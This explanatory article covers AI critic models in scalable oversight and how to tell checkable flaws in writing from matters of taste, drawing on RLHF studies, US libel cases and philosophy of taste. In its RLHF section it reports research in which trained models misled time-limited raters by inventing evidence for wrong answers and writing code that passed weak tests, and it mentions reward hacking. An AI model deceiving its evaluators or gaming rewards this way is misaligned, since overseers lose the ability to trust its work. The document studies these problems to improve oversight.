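# Objective flaws and matters of taste in critiques of open-ended writing

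## What is a critique, and why are AI systems asked to write them?

A critique points out, in words, a flaw in a piece of work. Teachers write critiques in the margins of essays, and referees write them on scientific papers. Since the early 2020s, AI developers have also trained language models to write them, mostly about the output of other language models. A model trained or prompted to write critiques is called a critic model.

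Critic models are part of scalable oversight, a branch of AI safety research that develops methods to help people judge AI work they could not judge well unaided. In computer code and mathematics, a test or a proof can often settle whether a critic is right. Essays, summaries, reports and stories usually have no such check. Some complaints about them are plainly true or false, such as a complaint that a date is wrong. Others depend on the reader. One careful editor may want to cut an opening paragraph that another wants to keep, and neither is mistaken. How far people can rely on AI critiques of writing depends a good deal on how much of the criticism is of each kind, and on whether anyone can tell which kind a given complaint is.

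Suppose a city council has tried out a cycle lane on one street, and a model must write a short briefing about the trial. The council has asked for the cost, the accident figures and the shopkeepers' objection. According to the source document, the trial cost 240,000 pounds and accidents fell from 40 to 30. Seven critiques of the draft come back:

1. The cost is wrong: 420,000 pounds in the draft, 240,000 in the source.
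2. Accidents did not fall by a third, as the draft has it.
3. The trial lasts six months in one place and a year in another.
4. The shopkeepers' objection is missing.
5. The draft concludes from one street that the whole city needs cycle lanes.
6. The briefing opens with cost and should open with safety.
7. "Game-changer" is the wrong word for this trial.

The flaw in the cost is checkable, meaning that a critic can show it to a competent reader by pointing to the text, the source, the request or the world. The complaint about "game-changer" is a matter of taste, since informed and careful readers can disagree about it without either being wrong. The complaint about the whole city is mixed. Anyone can check that the evidence comes from one street, but deciding how far one street supports a conclusion about a city takes judgment. Severity is a separate issue, and means how much a flaw matters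 to the worth of the whole piece. The cost error is severe because a councillor who budgets on 420,000 pounds will make a bad decision. A stray comma is also a real flaw, but it harms nobody, and a critique that is true but too minor to matter is called a nitpick.

### Training on human judgments

Language models first learn to predict text. To turn such a model into a useful assistant, developers train it further on people's judgments of its writing. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks into three steps. First, developers train the model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which is better, and use the choices to train a separate reward model that predicts which outputs people prefer.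 Third, the original model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers use a reward model because it would be too expensive to have people read every draft the model writes in training.

When a task can be checked mechanically, developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for passing a test or giving the correct final answer. A briefing for a council cannot be checked this way. It is closer to what researchers call a fuzzy task, one that has no clear criteria for success and that people judge unreliably.

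A preference also records little about the judgment behind it. If a rater prefers one briefing to another, the reward model receives the choice but not the reasons for it. The rater may have chosen the briefing because it gave the right cost, or only because it had a livelier first line. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and he calls the reward at best a proxy for the real objective.

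Problems arise when raters miss errors. If the people who rate cycle-lane briefings have two minutes each and rarely open the source, a draft with the wrong cost will score as well as one with the right cost, and a confident tone may affect the score more than accuracy does. Training then unintentionally favours confident drafts, whether or not their figures are right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect in small models of the time. In one task, the model had to answer a question about a passage several thousand words long and argue for its answer. The 35 raters, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. After RLHF with a reward model built on judgments of this kind of task, human approval rose by 6 percentage points, but correctness barely changed.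 On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. The trained model got better at selecting or inventing evidence for a wrong answer. In a second task, on programming, raters tended to write a couple of simple tests, and the model learned to produce partly wrong programs that passed them.

The time limits affect how these numbers should be interpreted. The correct answers to the reading questions came from people with no time limit, so people can answer them correctly when given enough time. But the people who supply training data usually work under time limits too.

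### What a critic adds

A critic model points out possible flaws so that the rater doesn't have to search the whole draft for them. For example, a rater who is told that the cost is 420,000 pounds in the draft and 240,000 in the source only has to check those two numbers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that it does what their clients wanted, but a second AI could pick out a few lines that might be flawed, and a person could quickly judge whether they are. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tried the idea on summaries, and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tried it on code.

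A training loop with a critic works roughly as follows. The model writes a draft and the critic lists its flaws. A person checks the list against the draft and the source, discards the false complaints, and rates the draft in light of the rest. Those ratings train the reward model, which in turn trains the writer. The person's verdicts on the complaints can also help train the critic.

All this assumes that judging work is easier than doing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states this assumption for many tasks, though not all, and draws support for it from complexity theory. With known algorithms, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponential time, yet anyone can check a proposed trip by following it. The comparison fits the complaint about the cost. It fits the complaint about "game-changer"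 poorly, because the rater can confirm just by looking that the word is there, but not that it is a fault.

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling for work that people cannot evaluate unaided. People first train an assistant on tasks they can judge themselves. That assistant then helps them evaluate a harder task, which lets them train a more capable assistant, and the process repeats. One example in the proposal is a model that writes fantasy novels. Judging each novel would mean reading all of it, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is narrower than writing the book. Leike and colleagues left open whether one assistant's mistakes would lead to larger ones in the next.

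Critiques are one form of such help. When a critique is too hard to check, another model can critique it. Repeating this process leads to debate, in which two copies of an AI point out flaws in each other's output to a human judge.

People with help don't necessarily judge better than people without it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) covers two studies of simple oversight methods in which evaluators knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. The methods brought no overall advantage, though in the first study, arguments for both answers improved accuracy on the cases the model got wrong. In the second, people became more confident in the model's answers after searching online, even when those answers were incorrect.

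Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found something similar on a larger scale, with 416 raters and 3,957 items that ranged from factual questions to unsafe plans by AI agents. Committees of three unaided raters were right on 62.5% of the items. Overall accuracy hardly changed when raters were given a shortlist of candidate answers with reasons (61.7%) or when the task was split into subtasks, many with the model's answer already filled in (64.5%). On the items that the model got wrong, however, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the shortlist and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the subtasks. Shi and colleagues present these as comparisons between conditions, not as proof that the help caused the drop. Both methods also differ from critique, which gives raters an objection instead of the model's own answers. An objection may or may not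 be enough to make them more alert.

Some reward models, called generative reward models, now write critiques of two answers before picking the better one. Developers usually reward them for picking the right answer, which they could do half the time by guessing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared such critiques with human ones in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They found that even in strong models, some 20 to 30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques. The figure was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models from 2025. In one of their examples, the reward model correctly prefers one account of the French Revolution, but it does so because of the account's structure and declares both accounts factually correct. The human critic preferred the same account because the other one got the history wrong.

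Wang and colleagues therefore changed the reward to give one point for a right choice, plus a bonus if the main criticisms overlap enough with a human's, and nothing for a wrong choice. In their experiments, this produced better reward models than rewarding the choice alone.

### Measuring critics and the people who judge them

A critic can be measured by its precision, the share of the flaws it reports that are real, and its recall, the share of real flaws that it reports. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) applies both measures by splitting a critique into individual claims. Precision is then the proportion of those claims that are factual, and recall is the proportion of claims in a reference critique that the critique covers.

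Suppose a critic reports three flaws in the cycle-lane briefing: the wrong cost, the missing objection and a misspelt street name. The street name is spelt correctly, so two of the three reports are right and precision is 2/3. If the briefing's real flaws are the first four on the list above, the critic has found two of the four and recall is 1/2. If all seven count as real flaws, recall for the same critique drops to 2/7. Recall for writing therefore always depends on which complaints someone has decided to count as flaws.

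Precision or recall alone is easy to inflate. A critic that complains about everything will have high recall, and one that reports only the flaw it is surest of will have high precision. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. With precision at 2/3 and recall at 1/2, F1 is 0.57. Wang and colleagues used F1 to measure overlap with human critiques partly because recall alone tended to cause reward hacking, where a model collects reward without doing what its developers intended.

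Deciding which flaws are real usually means asking several people and seeing how far they give the same label to the same item, which is their inter-annotator agreement. The raw percentage flatters them, since people who answer at random will also agree fairly often. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

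where the expected disagreement is what chance would produce from the same pool of answers. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The measure works for any number of raters, for scales as well as for yes/no answers, and when some answers are missing.

If two raters each answer ten yes/no questions about whether a critique is correct and agree on eight, their observed disagreement is 2/10, or 0.2. Suppose their 20 pooled answers split evenly between yes and no. Any answer drawn at random then differs from ten of the other 19, so the expected disagreement is 10/19, or 0.526. Alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.526 = 0.62. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. By that standard, these raters' alpha is too low even for tentative conclusions, although they agreed on 80% of the questions.

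The same 80% agreement can even be no better than chance. Suppose two raters read the same ten sentences of a draft and each flags a different one as flawed. They agree on the eight sentences that neither flagged. Their 20 labels are 18 no's and two yeses, so the expected disagreement is only 0.189, and alpha is −0.06, slightly worse than chance. Anyone who asks people to mark flaws in fairly good writing will run into this problem, because most of the sentences have no flaws.

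A low alpha doesn't show why raters disagree. They may have been careless, the instructions may have been vague, or the question may have been a matter of taste. Raters can also have a high alpha and still be wrong. If accidents fall from 40 to 30, two raters who both divide the drop of ten by 30 instead of 40 will agree perfectly that accidents fell by a third, when they fell by a quarter.

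## What makes a flaw in a piece of writing checkable?

Checkable flaws come in four kinds, depending on what a critic compares the draft with. A critic can check the draft against its source for misreporting, against facts about the world for errors, against itself for contradictions, and against the request for missing content or broken rules of length and format.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, covers a similar set of flaws: unsupported citations, errors in mathematics and numbers, and internal inconsistencies. It doesn't include failures to follow a request, probably because no one gives scientists a list of points their paper must cover. According to the paper, the benchmark's results don't measure the overall quality of a review.

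### Comparing a draft with its source

A reader can check the complaint about the cost of the cycle-lane trial by comparing the figure in the draft with the passage it reports in the source document. The reader first has to make sure that both figures cover the same thing, which can take some care. If 420,000 pounds were the cost of the trial plus a year's maintenance, and 240,000 pounds the cost of the trial alone, both could be right. If both figures cover the same thing, comparing them settles the dispute.

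Readers can check a draft against its source only if they can open the source. When a draft relies on a confidential report or an unrecorded interview, a critic may be right about a misreport but unable to show it. Paraphrases are also harder to check than figures and quotations. Suppose that, according to the source, most traders were "uneasy about parking", and the draft has "shopkeepers opposed the lane". The writer and the critic can compare the two lines and still disagree about whether unease amounts to opposition.

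### Comparing it with the world

A draft can match its source and still be false, because the source may be wrong. If the source document says the trial cost 240,000 pounds but it actually cost 260,000, a briefing that repeats the document's figure misinforms the council.

To check a claim against the world, a reader identifies what is supposed to have happened, where and when, then works out which record would look different if the claim were false, and finds it. An invoice or a police accident log can settle a dispute because it is closer to the event than the draft is. Sometimes arithmetic is enough, since anyone who accepts the two accident counts has to accept that the draft's "third" is wrong.

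A vague claim such as "the trial was popular" can't be checked against a record until someone specifies who liked the trial and what would show that they did. Until then, a critic who calls the claim false has no more evidence than the writer who made it. The critic could instead object that the claim is too vague to check, which is often a fair complaint.

### Comparing it with itself

To show a contradiction, the critic quotes both passages. The reader checks that they concern the same thing, at the same time and in the same sense, and looks for a reading that makes both true. If there isn't one, at least one passage is wrong. The reader can see this without knowing the subject, but needs the source to find out which passage to correct.

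A charitable reading can remove an apparent contradiction. "The council approved the trial for six months" and "the trial ran for a year" fit together if the council extended it. But a determined reader can imagine a story that reconciles almost anything, so a reasonable limit is that the words must allow the story. "The trial lasted six months" and "the trial lasted a year" can't both be true of the same trial, because if the council extended it to a year, it didn't last six months.

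Experts sometimes disagree about whether evidence contradicts a claim or merely fails to support it. For *CLAIMCHECK*, Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025) had five AI researchers classify the criticisms in reviews of papers rejected by a large AI conference. In a pilot with five reviews, some of the researchers disagreed about when evidence was contradictory rather than insufficient. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.45 for the label "insufficient evidence" but only 0.18 for "contradictory evidence".

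### Comparing it with the request

To check a draft against a request, a reader splits the request into separate demands and looks for each one in the draft, even if the wording differs. For example, if a council asks for the cost, the accident figures and the shopkeepers' objection, the reader looks for those three things. Readers can check length and format rules the same way, and a computer can often do it.

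A critic can't point to something that is missing. To confirm that a draft leaves out the shopkeepers' objection, the critic has to search the whole draft, whereas the writer can refute the complaint by quoting a single sentence. The search takes a minute in a short briefing, but in a 300-page report the critic could overlook an objection that appears in an appendix.

Flaws are harder to check when the request is ambiguous. The council asked for a "short" briefing, and a critic can show that the draft has 900 words but can't prove that this is too long. Similarly, a draft that mentions "some concerns among traders" may or may not cover the objection adequately. The council can say what it meant, but a writer who followed another reasonable interpretation didn't make a mistake. Omissions are even harder to judge when nobody asked for the missing material, because the critic has no list of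 requirements to check the draft against.

### True, cheap to verify, agreed on and important

When people call a critique objective, they may mean that it is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks, that it is easy to verify, that people agree on it, or that it matters. The complaint about the cost has all four properties, but many others have only some of them.

Suppose the briefing says that more people cycled down the street in 1935 than do today, and a critic objects that this is false. The critic is either right or wrong, because some definite number of people cycled there in 1935. But finding out could take a week in the archives, and if nobody counted at the time, there may be no evidence to find. A claim can thus be true or false without being checkable in practice. An editor with an afternoon to spare may also be able to check an error that a rater with three minutes, like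 those in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, cannot.

Some observations are easy to verify but don't establish a flaw. Anyone can confirm that a draft's longest sentence has 48 words, but that doesn't show the sentence is too long. A critic who cites such a number can make a complaint look more solid than it is.

People can also agree on a complaint because they share a prejudice. Many English speakers learned at school that splitting an infinitive, as in "to boldly go", is an error. Two editors who learned the rule will flag the same sentences and may reach an alpha near 1, although good writers have split infinitives for centuries without confusing readers. Philosophers disagree about what could make a judgment of style correct, but agreement between people with the same schooling is weak evidence that one is correct.

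Disagreement doesn't prove that a question is a matter of taste. Criticisms of scientific papers often concern questions that have an answer, such as whether someone had already published the same method. Yet when researchers in the pilot by Ou and colleagues rated how well-founded each criticism was and how far it rested on subjective factors, their agreement (alpha) was below 0.2 on both questions. The pilot covered only five reviews, but it suggests that asking people, even experts, whether a criticism is subjective is not a reliable way to find out.

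A flaw's importance is separate from how easily it can be checked. If the draft had given the cost as 240,100 pounds, the error would be easy to find and beyond dispute, but no councillor would decide differently because of it. Generalising from one street to the whole city could cost the council millions, yet no document settles whether doing so is justified.

A flaw is checkable only if there is a fact about whether the text has it and a competent reader can get the evidence. Readers who look at that evidence usually agree, but their agreement results from the check and can't replace it.

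### How American courts separate fact from opinion

American judges have had to make a similar distinction in libel cases. People can sue over false statements that damage their reputation, but the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech. In 1974, the Supreme Court remarked that under this amendment there is no such thing as a false idea. Lower courts took this to mean that nobody could be liable for an opinion, so they needed a way to tell opinions from statements of fact.

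One federal appeals court set out a test in the D.C. Circuit's *Ollman v. Evans* (1984). Bertell Ollman, a Marxist political scientist, was in line to head a department at the University of Maryland when two newspaper columnists questioned his intentions as a teacher. They quoted an unnamed political scientist, who said that Ollman had "no status within the profession". Ollman sued. The court considered four factors:

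- whether the words have a precise meaning that people generally share;
- whether anyone could prove or disprove the statement;
- how the rest of the article affects the way an average reader would take it;
- how the wider setting affects this, including the type of writing.

The court's clear example of a statement of fact was that Mr. Jones had ten drinks at an office party and sideswiped two vehicles on the way home. Its clear example of an opinion was that he is a despicable politician. "Mr. Jones is an alcoholic" is harder to classify, because it is a conclusion that may imply events the speaker hasn't mentioned. On precision, the D.C. Circuit drew on earlier cases in which a judge could sue over being called "corrupt" but not "incompetent", and in which "sloppy and irresponsible reporting" was too imprecise to support a suit. It acknowledged that statements fall on a spectrum of verifiability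 rather than into two neat groups.

Ollman lost. The majority found "no status" the most troublesome statement in the column but treated it as opinion, partly because it appeared on an opinion page and partly because the column mentioned his post at a respected university. They wrote that the same words would be treated differently in an academic publication that rated scholars. Judge Bork agreed with the outcome but not the reasoning. He argued that a claim about what other people think of a scholar is, taken alone, a claim of fact, and that a simple division between "opinion" and "fact" is too crude for such a case.

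The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990) ended the special protection for opinion. After a brawl at a high school wrestling match, a sports columnist wrote that anyone who was there knew that the coach, Michael Milkovich, had lied under oath about it. A lower court dismissed Milkovich's suit because it considered the column opinion, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision. Someone who says "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that they know facts showing Jones told an untruth, and adding "in my opinion" doesn't remove that implication.

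According to the U.S. Supreme Court, a libel case like Milkovich v. Lorain Journal depends on whether the statement implies something that the person suing could prove false. As a contrasting example, the Court said nobody could prove false the statement that a mayor shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin. The claim that Milkovich lied under oath can be tested, in part by comparing what he said at a hearing of the school athletic association with what he later said in court, much as a reader checks a draft for contradictions. The justices also recalled an earlier ruling, which accepted that some false statements go unpunished when the person suing has the burden of proof, because nobody can prove them false. A false claim about cyclists in 1935 could go uncorrected for the same reason.

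The Supreme Court declined to adopt a list of factors for sorting opinion from fact. In *Demystifying the Law on Opinion and Embracing Milkovich*, Counts and Argentieri describe a lawyer at a media law conference who pleaded for a return to the clarity of the earlier four factors. They consider his or her complaint unwarranted.

Dan Moldea wrote a book about organised crime and professional football, and sued when a *New York Times* reviewer found "too much sloppy journalism" in it. In *Moldea v. New York Times Co* (1994), a majority of the D.C. Circuit judges let the suit go ahead. They reasoned that "sloppy" has measurable aspects when it describes investigative journalism, even though it may be hard to quantify by itself, just as "clumsy hands" has a fairly clear meaning when applied to a brain surgeon. They also thought a jury could find that two of the reviewer's supporting examples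 misdescribed the book.

Later that year the same judges changed their minds. In the second *Moldea v. New York Times Co* (1994), they held that a reviewer's interpretation is protected if it is "supportable", meaning that it is a rational account of something the reviewer can point to in the book, or of something the book leaves out. One disputed passage in the review said that Moldea "revives the discredited notion" that the owner of a football team had been murdered. Moldea hints at murder on pages 319 to 326 but doesn't present evidence that the death was an accident until page 360. The judges still thought a jury could reasonably find the reviewer's description false. But they held that it was protected because a reviewer could also reasonably suggest that Moldea had revived the idea to build suspense. A reviewer who accused the book of racism with nothing in the text to support it would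 not be protected.

The D.C. Circuit also distinguished between whether a statement is false and whether the error is important. If a newspaper reports 35 burglary convictions for someone who has 34, the report is false, but a suit over it is unlikely to succeed because the damaging part, that the person is a habitual burglar, is true.

The Supreme Court has said that a statement can still imply a factual claim when it begins with "in my opinion", and this principle is useful for judging critiques. A critic model that writes "I feel the cost may be off" has still made a claim that the source can refute. Words such as "sloppy" or "careless" may also contain factual claims, which we can identify by asking what the critic would point to in support.

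The comparison stops there because courts and overseers have different aims. A court decides whether someone owes damages for what they said, and it sides with the speaker when the truth is a close question so that people aren't afraid to speak. An overseer who uses critiques to train a model has no reason to give the critic that advantage. Under the *Moldea* standard, two incompatible readings of a book can both be supportable, so a critique that would be safe in court may still be wrong.

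### Sorting the seven critiques

The complaints about the cycle-lane briefing sort as follows.

| Critique | What to compare the draft with | What this settles |
|---|---|---|
| The cost is wrong | The source | The complaint: 420,000 pounds against 240,000 |
| Accidents did not fall by a third | The source, with arithmetic | The complaint: ten in 40 is a quarter |
| The trial lasts six months in one place and a year in another | Itself | The complaint, if the wording rules out an extension |
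| The shopkeepers' objection is missing | The request | The complaint, after a search of the whole draft |
| One street doesn't show that the whole city needs cycle lanes | The source | Only that the evidence comes from one street |
| It should open with safety | Nothing available | Only that it opens with cost |
| "Game-changer" is the wrong word | Nothing available | Only that the word is there |

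The first four critiques pass and the last three do not. But the results depend on the documents as well as the complaints. If the council had asked for safety first, the complaint about the opening would pass as easily as the one about the missing objection.

### Rewording a critique

Whether a flaw is checkable depends partly on how the critic describes it. A reader can't check "the tone is off" because it gives no standard and no place in the draft. "The council asked for formal language, and line 3 uses slang" may describe the same problem, but a reader can check it in a minute because it gives a place, a standard, and a mismatch between the two. If the critic gives only the place, as in "the tone of line 3 is off", the reader knows where to look but not what to look for.

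The objection to "game-changer" can also be made easier to check. If the council has a style guide that bans the word, the critic only has to cite the guide. If there is no style guide but the source describes the results as preliminary, the critic can object that "game-changer" makes them sound settled. That objection is partly checkable, because a reader can confirm what is in the source but has to judge how much the word implies.

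The wording of a critique can sometimes make it hard to tell what the complaint is about. Ou and colleagues found that reviewers of scientific papers may call something unclear when they are objecting to something other than the writing. For example, a reviewer who writes "It is unclear whether method X differs meaningfully from method Y" is questioning whether the method is new, so comparing the two methods might answer the objection when rewriting the paragraph wouldn't.

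Sadallah, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive*, studied the wording of 1,430 comments from peer reviews, mostly from AI conferences. Three people rated each comment from 1 to 5 on several aspects. Grounding and specificity is how clearly the comment identifies a part of the paper and its problem. Verifiability is how well the reviewer supports a claim with reasoning, common knowledge or references. Actionability is how easily the paper's authors could turn the comment into a change. For example, "the number of baselines is a bit small" scored 2 for actionability, because the authors would have to guess which baselines (existing methods that a new one has to beat) to add.

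Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.39 for grounding and specificity, 0.46 for verifiability and 0.56 for actionability, all below the 0.667 threshold for tentative conclusions. People who rate how checkable a comment is will therefore often give different scores, at least on a five-point scale.

Backing up a claim is also not quite the same as making it checkable. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026) gives examples of review comments scored for verifiability. One reviewer objected that lines 102 to 106 of a paper were misleading because the phrase "such distribution" could not refer to anything discussed above. The comment scored only 3 because it lacked a fuller explanation, although a reader could probably settle it by checking the preceding lines. Another comment, that an artificially created dataset "might have a lot of noise", counted as mostly verifiable because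 the reviewer gave a reason, even though "might" makes the claim very hard to prove wrong.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a large AI conference. A system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 read newly submitted reviews and privately sent the reviewers suggestions, including requests for specifics where a comment was vague. Where a reviewer had asked something that the paper already answered, the system pointed to the relevant section, much as a writer can refute a charge of omission by quoting the sentence. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group, and adopted 12,222 suggestions. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative. This is good evidence that prompting makes reviews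 more specific, though a specific criticism can still be mistaken.

Models did less well when they had to reword criticisms themselves. Ou and colleagues asked four models from 2024 and early 2025 to make reviewers' criticisms more specific. Two judges then compared 20 pairs of original and reworded criticisms per model without knowing which was which. They saw no difference in 45% to 77.5% of cases, depending on the model. Many of the new versions were just more polite, and some were harder to check than the originals. For example, GPT-4o turned a complaint that began with "Line 78" into a smoother one with no line number. OpenAI's o3-mini produced the most improvements, in 30% of cases, but it also changed the meaning most often, in 17.5%.

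Human critics also risk changing the meaning of a criticism when they make it easier to check. If a critic finds a briefing flippant but reports only the slang in line 3 because it is easy to prove, the writer can replace that one word, and the tone will still be off. Another briefing may contain no slang and still seem flippant to every councillor.

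## Are judgments of style and quality more than personal preference?

If every councillor finds a briefing flippant, the complaint seems to be about the briefing and not just about one reader, even if nobody can point to the words responsible. Philosophers' accounts of such judgments imply different predictions about whether readers will agree more with practice. Researchers can test these predictions by giving the same texts to many people.

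The draft briefing says, "The trial was a game-changer that breathed new life into a tired street." One editor calls this sentence trite, while another calls it lively and wants to keep it.

### Hume's practised judges

David Hume warns in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that people agree about style less than they seem to. Everyone praises simplicity and condemns affectation, because praise and blame are part of what the words mean. The agreement vanishes when critics turn to particular works. Both editors would accept that triteness is a fault, but they disagree about whether the sentence is trite.

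Hume argues that people believe all tastes are equal only when they compare works of similar quality. Nobody, he says, pays attention to a reader who ranks John Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton. He still takes the case for equal tastes seriously. On that view, a feeling can't be false because, unlike an opinion about a fact, it refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand readers could have a thousand different feelings about a poem and all be right.

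His own standard is the joint verdict of good critics, who have sound sense, fine perception and practice in judging, have compared many works, and are free of prejudice. Practice includes reading a piece more than once, because the first reading is hurried and confused. Freedom from prejudice includes reading as the intended audience would, so an editor should judge the sentence about the street as a councillor would, not as a lover of novels would.

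To explain fine perception, Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One likes it except for a hint of leather, and the other except for a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. In criticism, a general principle can serve as similar evidence. The critic states the principle, illustrates it with examples whose effect the doubter already feels, and shows that it applies to the new case. For example, an editor could show her colleague sentences containing stock phrases he already finds stale, then argue that "breathed new life into" is also a stock phrase. Hume adds that the men's palates would have been just as good if nobody had emptied the barrel, though it would have been harder to convince the bystanders.

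One objection to Hume is that we can't identify good judges without already knowing which judgments are good. Hume answers that whether someone has good sense and no prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. This answer works well for practice and prejudice but less well for fine perception, which is hard to demonstrate without independent evidence, such as the key found in the barrel in Hume's story about wine tasters.

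Hume thinks even good critics will differ because of their temperaments and the customs of their age and country. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and one reader may like concise prose while another likes it ornate. Hume calls such differences blameless and says no standard can settle them. He would therefore expect practised readers to agree on large differences in quality but not on every choice of style. Practice may end a dispute between editors if one of them has read too few briefings to recognise "breathed new life into the street" as a cliché, but it may not if she simply likes colourful prose.

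### Sibley on what a critic can prove

In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), Frank Sibley separates two kinds of remark about art. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can notice that a novel has many characters, but it takes perceptiveness to notice that they never come to life. Sibley calls a word an aesthetic term if applying it requires such perceptiveness, and "trite" is one of his examples.

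Aesthetic qualities depend on plain features. If the sentence about the street is trite, it is trite because of "game-changer" and "breathed new life into", which anyone can find. But Sibley argues that no list of plain features guarantees that an aesthetic term applies. He contrasts such terms with "intelligent", where being good at chess can count only in favour of using the word, and nobody can deny that it fits a person who has enough abilities of this sort. A regular metre, however, may make one poem powerful and another monotonous. Similarly, if a novelist gave the sentence about the street to a pompous councillor, its stock phrases might be a strength.

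The plain features of a work can rule out an aesthetic description. A painting entirely in pale pastels can't be garish, and the sentence "The trial cost 240,000 pounds" can't be florid. A reader can therefore sometimes refute a critique of style by pointing to the text, though a critic can't prove one that way.

Critics persuade people by other means. They point out details, draw comparisons, repeat themselves, and ask how the work would change if one detail were different. An editor might put the revision "The trial improved the street" next to the original and read both aloud. Her colleague may then hear that the original is stale, or that the revision is dull. Sibley thinks critics can do no more than this, and that a critic who fails to persuade someone may eventually decide that one of them lacks sensitivity.

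Sibley writes about the ability to notice qualities and sets aside personal liking. Two editors could both notice that a phrase is worn and still disagree about whether they mind it. His account suggests that readers learn more from examples than from rules. He imagines someone with no taste who works out rules by watching what others admire. This person would often say the right thing, but a slight change in the object could make the rules fail without warning.

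### Disagreement without a mistake

The two editors may also disagree without either being at fault. In the 2000s, the philosopher Max Kölbel and the linguist Peter Lasersohn developed theories of how this could happen. Kölbel calls a disagreement faultless when one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. Lasersohn proposed that sentences containing words such as "fun" and "tasty" are true or false only relative to a judge. "That sentence is lively" could then be true relative to one editor and false relative to the other.

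If judgments of style are true only relative to a reader's taste, it is harder to explain why two editors disagree when one calls a sentence lively and the other calls it trite. If the first editor only means that she finds the sentence lively, her colleague can agree that she does and still find it trite. Defenders of the relative view reply that one editor accepts the same claim that the other rejects, and no one person could consistently do both. Critics doubt that this is enough for a disagreement, since each editor can admit that the other's judgment is true relative to the other's taste.

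If the disagreement is faultless, more time and better information may not bring the editors any closer. They might still agree about many other sentences, because people with similar backgrounds often have similar tastes. Some agreement is therefore compatible with Kölbel and Lasersohn's views, and some disagreement is compatible with Hume's. We learn more by checking which disagreements shrink when readers practise, compare notes or no longer see irrelevant information.

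### Fifty-three readers and 300 essays

*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) examines how educated people grade writing when nobody controls their standards. Fifty-three distinguished readers graded 300 papers by first-year college students of widely varying ability, choosing from nine possible grades. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives.

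Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received seven, eight or all nine. With 53 readers, though, a few eccentric grades are enough to fill the scale, so the correlations between readers are more informative. The correlation between two readers would be 1 if their grades rose and fell together perfectly and 0 if the grades were unrelated. The median was 0.31, so one reader's grades typically accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in another's (0.31 squared is 0.096).

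Diederich and colleagues attributed more than half of the variation in grades to chance or to the preferences of individual readers. In the rest, they found a substantial core of agreement about general merit, along with five "schools of thought". They identified the schools by using factor analysis to find groups of readers whose grades tended to rise and fall together. They then used the readers' comments to name the five factors ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording (Haswell and Elliot, 2019, *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*). A reader who cares most about ideas and one who cares most about wording could both grade carefully and still rank two essays in opposite orders.

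An earlier, smaller study gives stronger evidence for a core of agreement among readers than for distinct schools of readers. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, analysed 20 readers' grades for 38 essays. They found a large general factor, which means the readers all agreed considerably, and three weak groups that may have arisen by chance.

In the 1961 study, readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another. Hume might attribute this to practice. But the English teachers may have graded more consistently without having better taste, since a more consistent grader's scores tend to correlate better with everyone else's.

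Averaging brings out what readers have in common. If a typical pair of readers has a correlation of r, a standard formula (Spearman–Brown) estimates the reliability of the average of k readers' grades:

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Reliability here means the correlation we would expect between the average rating of k readers and that of another k similar readers. With r at 0.31, reliability is 0.57 for three readers, 0.82 for ten and 0.96 for 53. Two groups of 53 readers would therefore rank the essays in almost the same order, even though the readers within each group agree poorly. We would expect this if all the readers were measuring the same thing, each with some random error.

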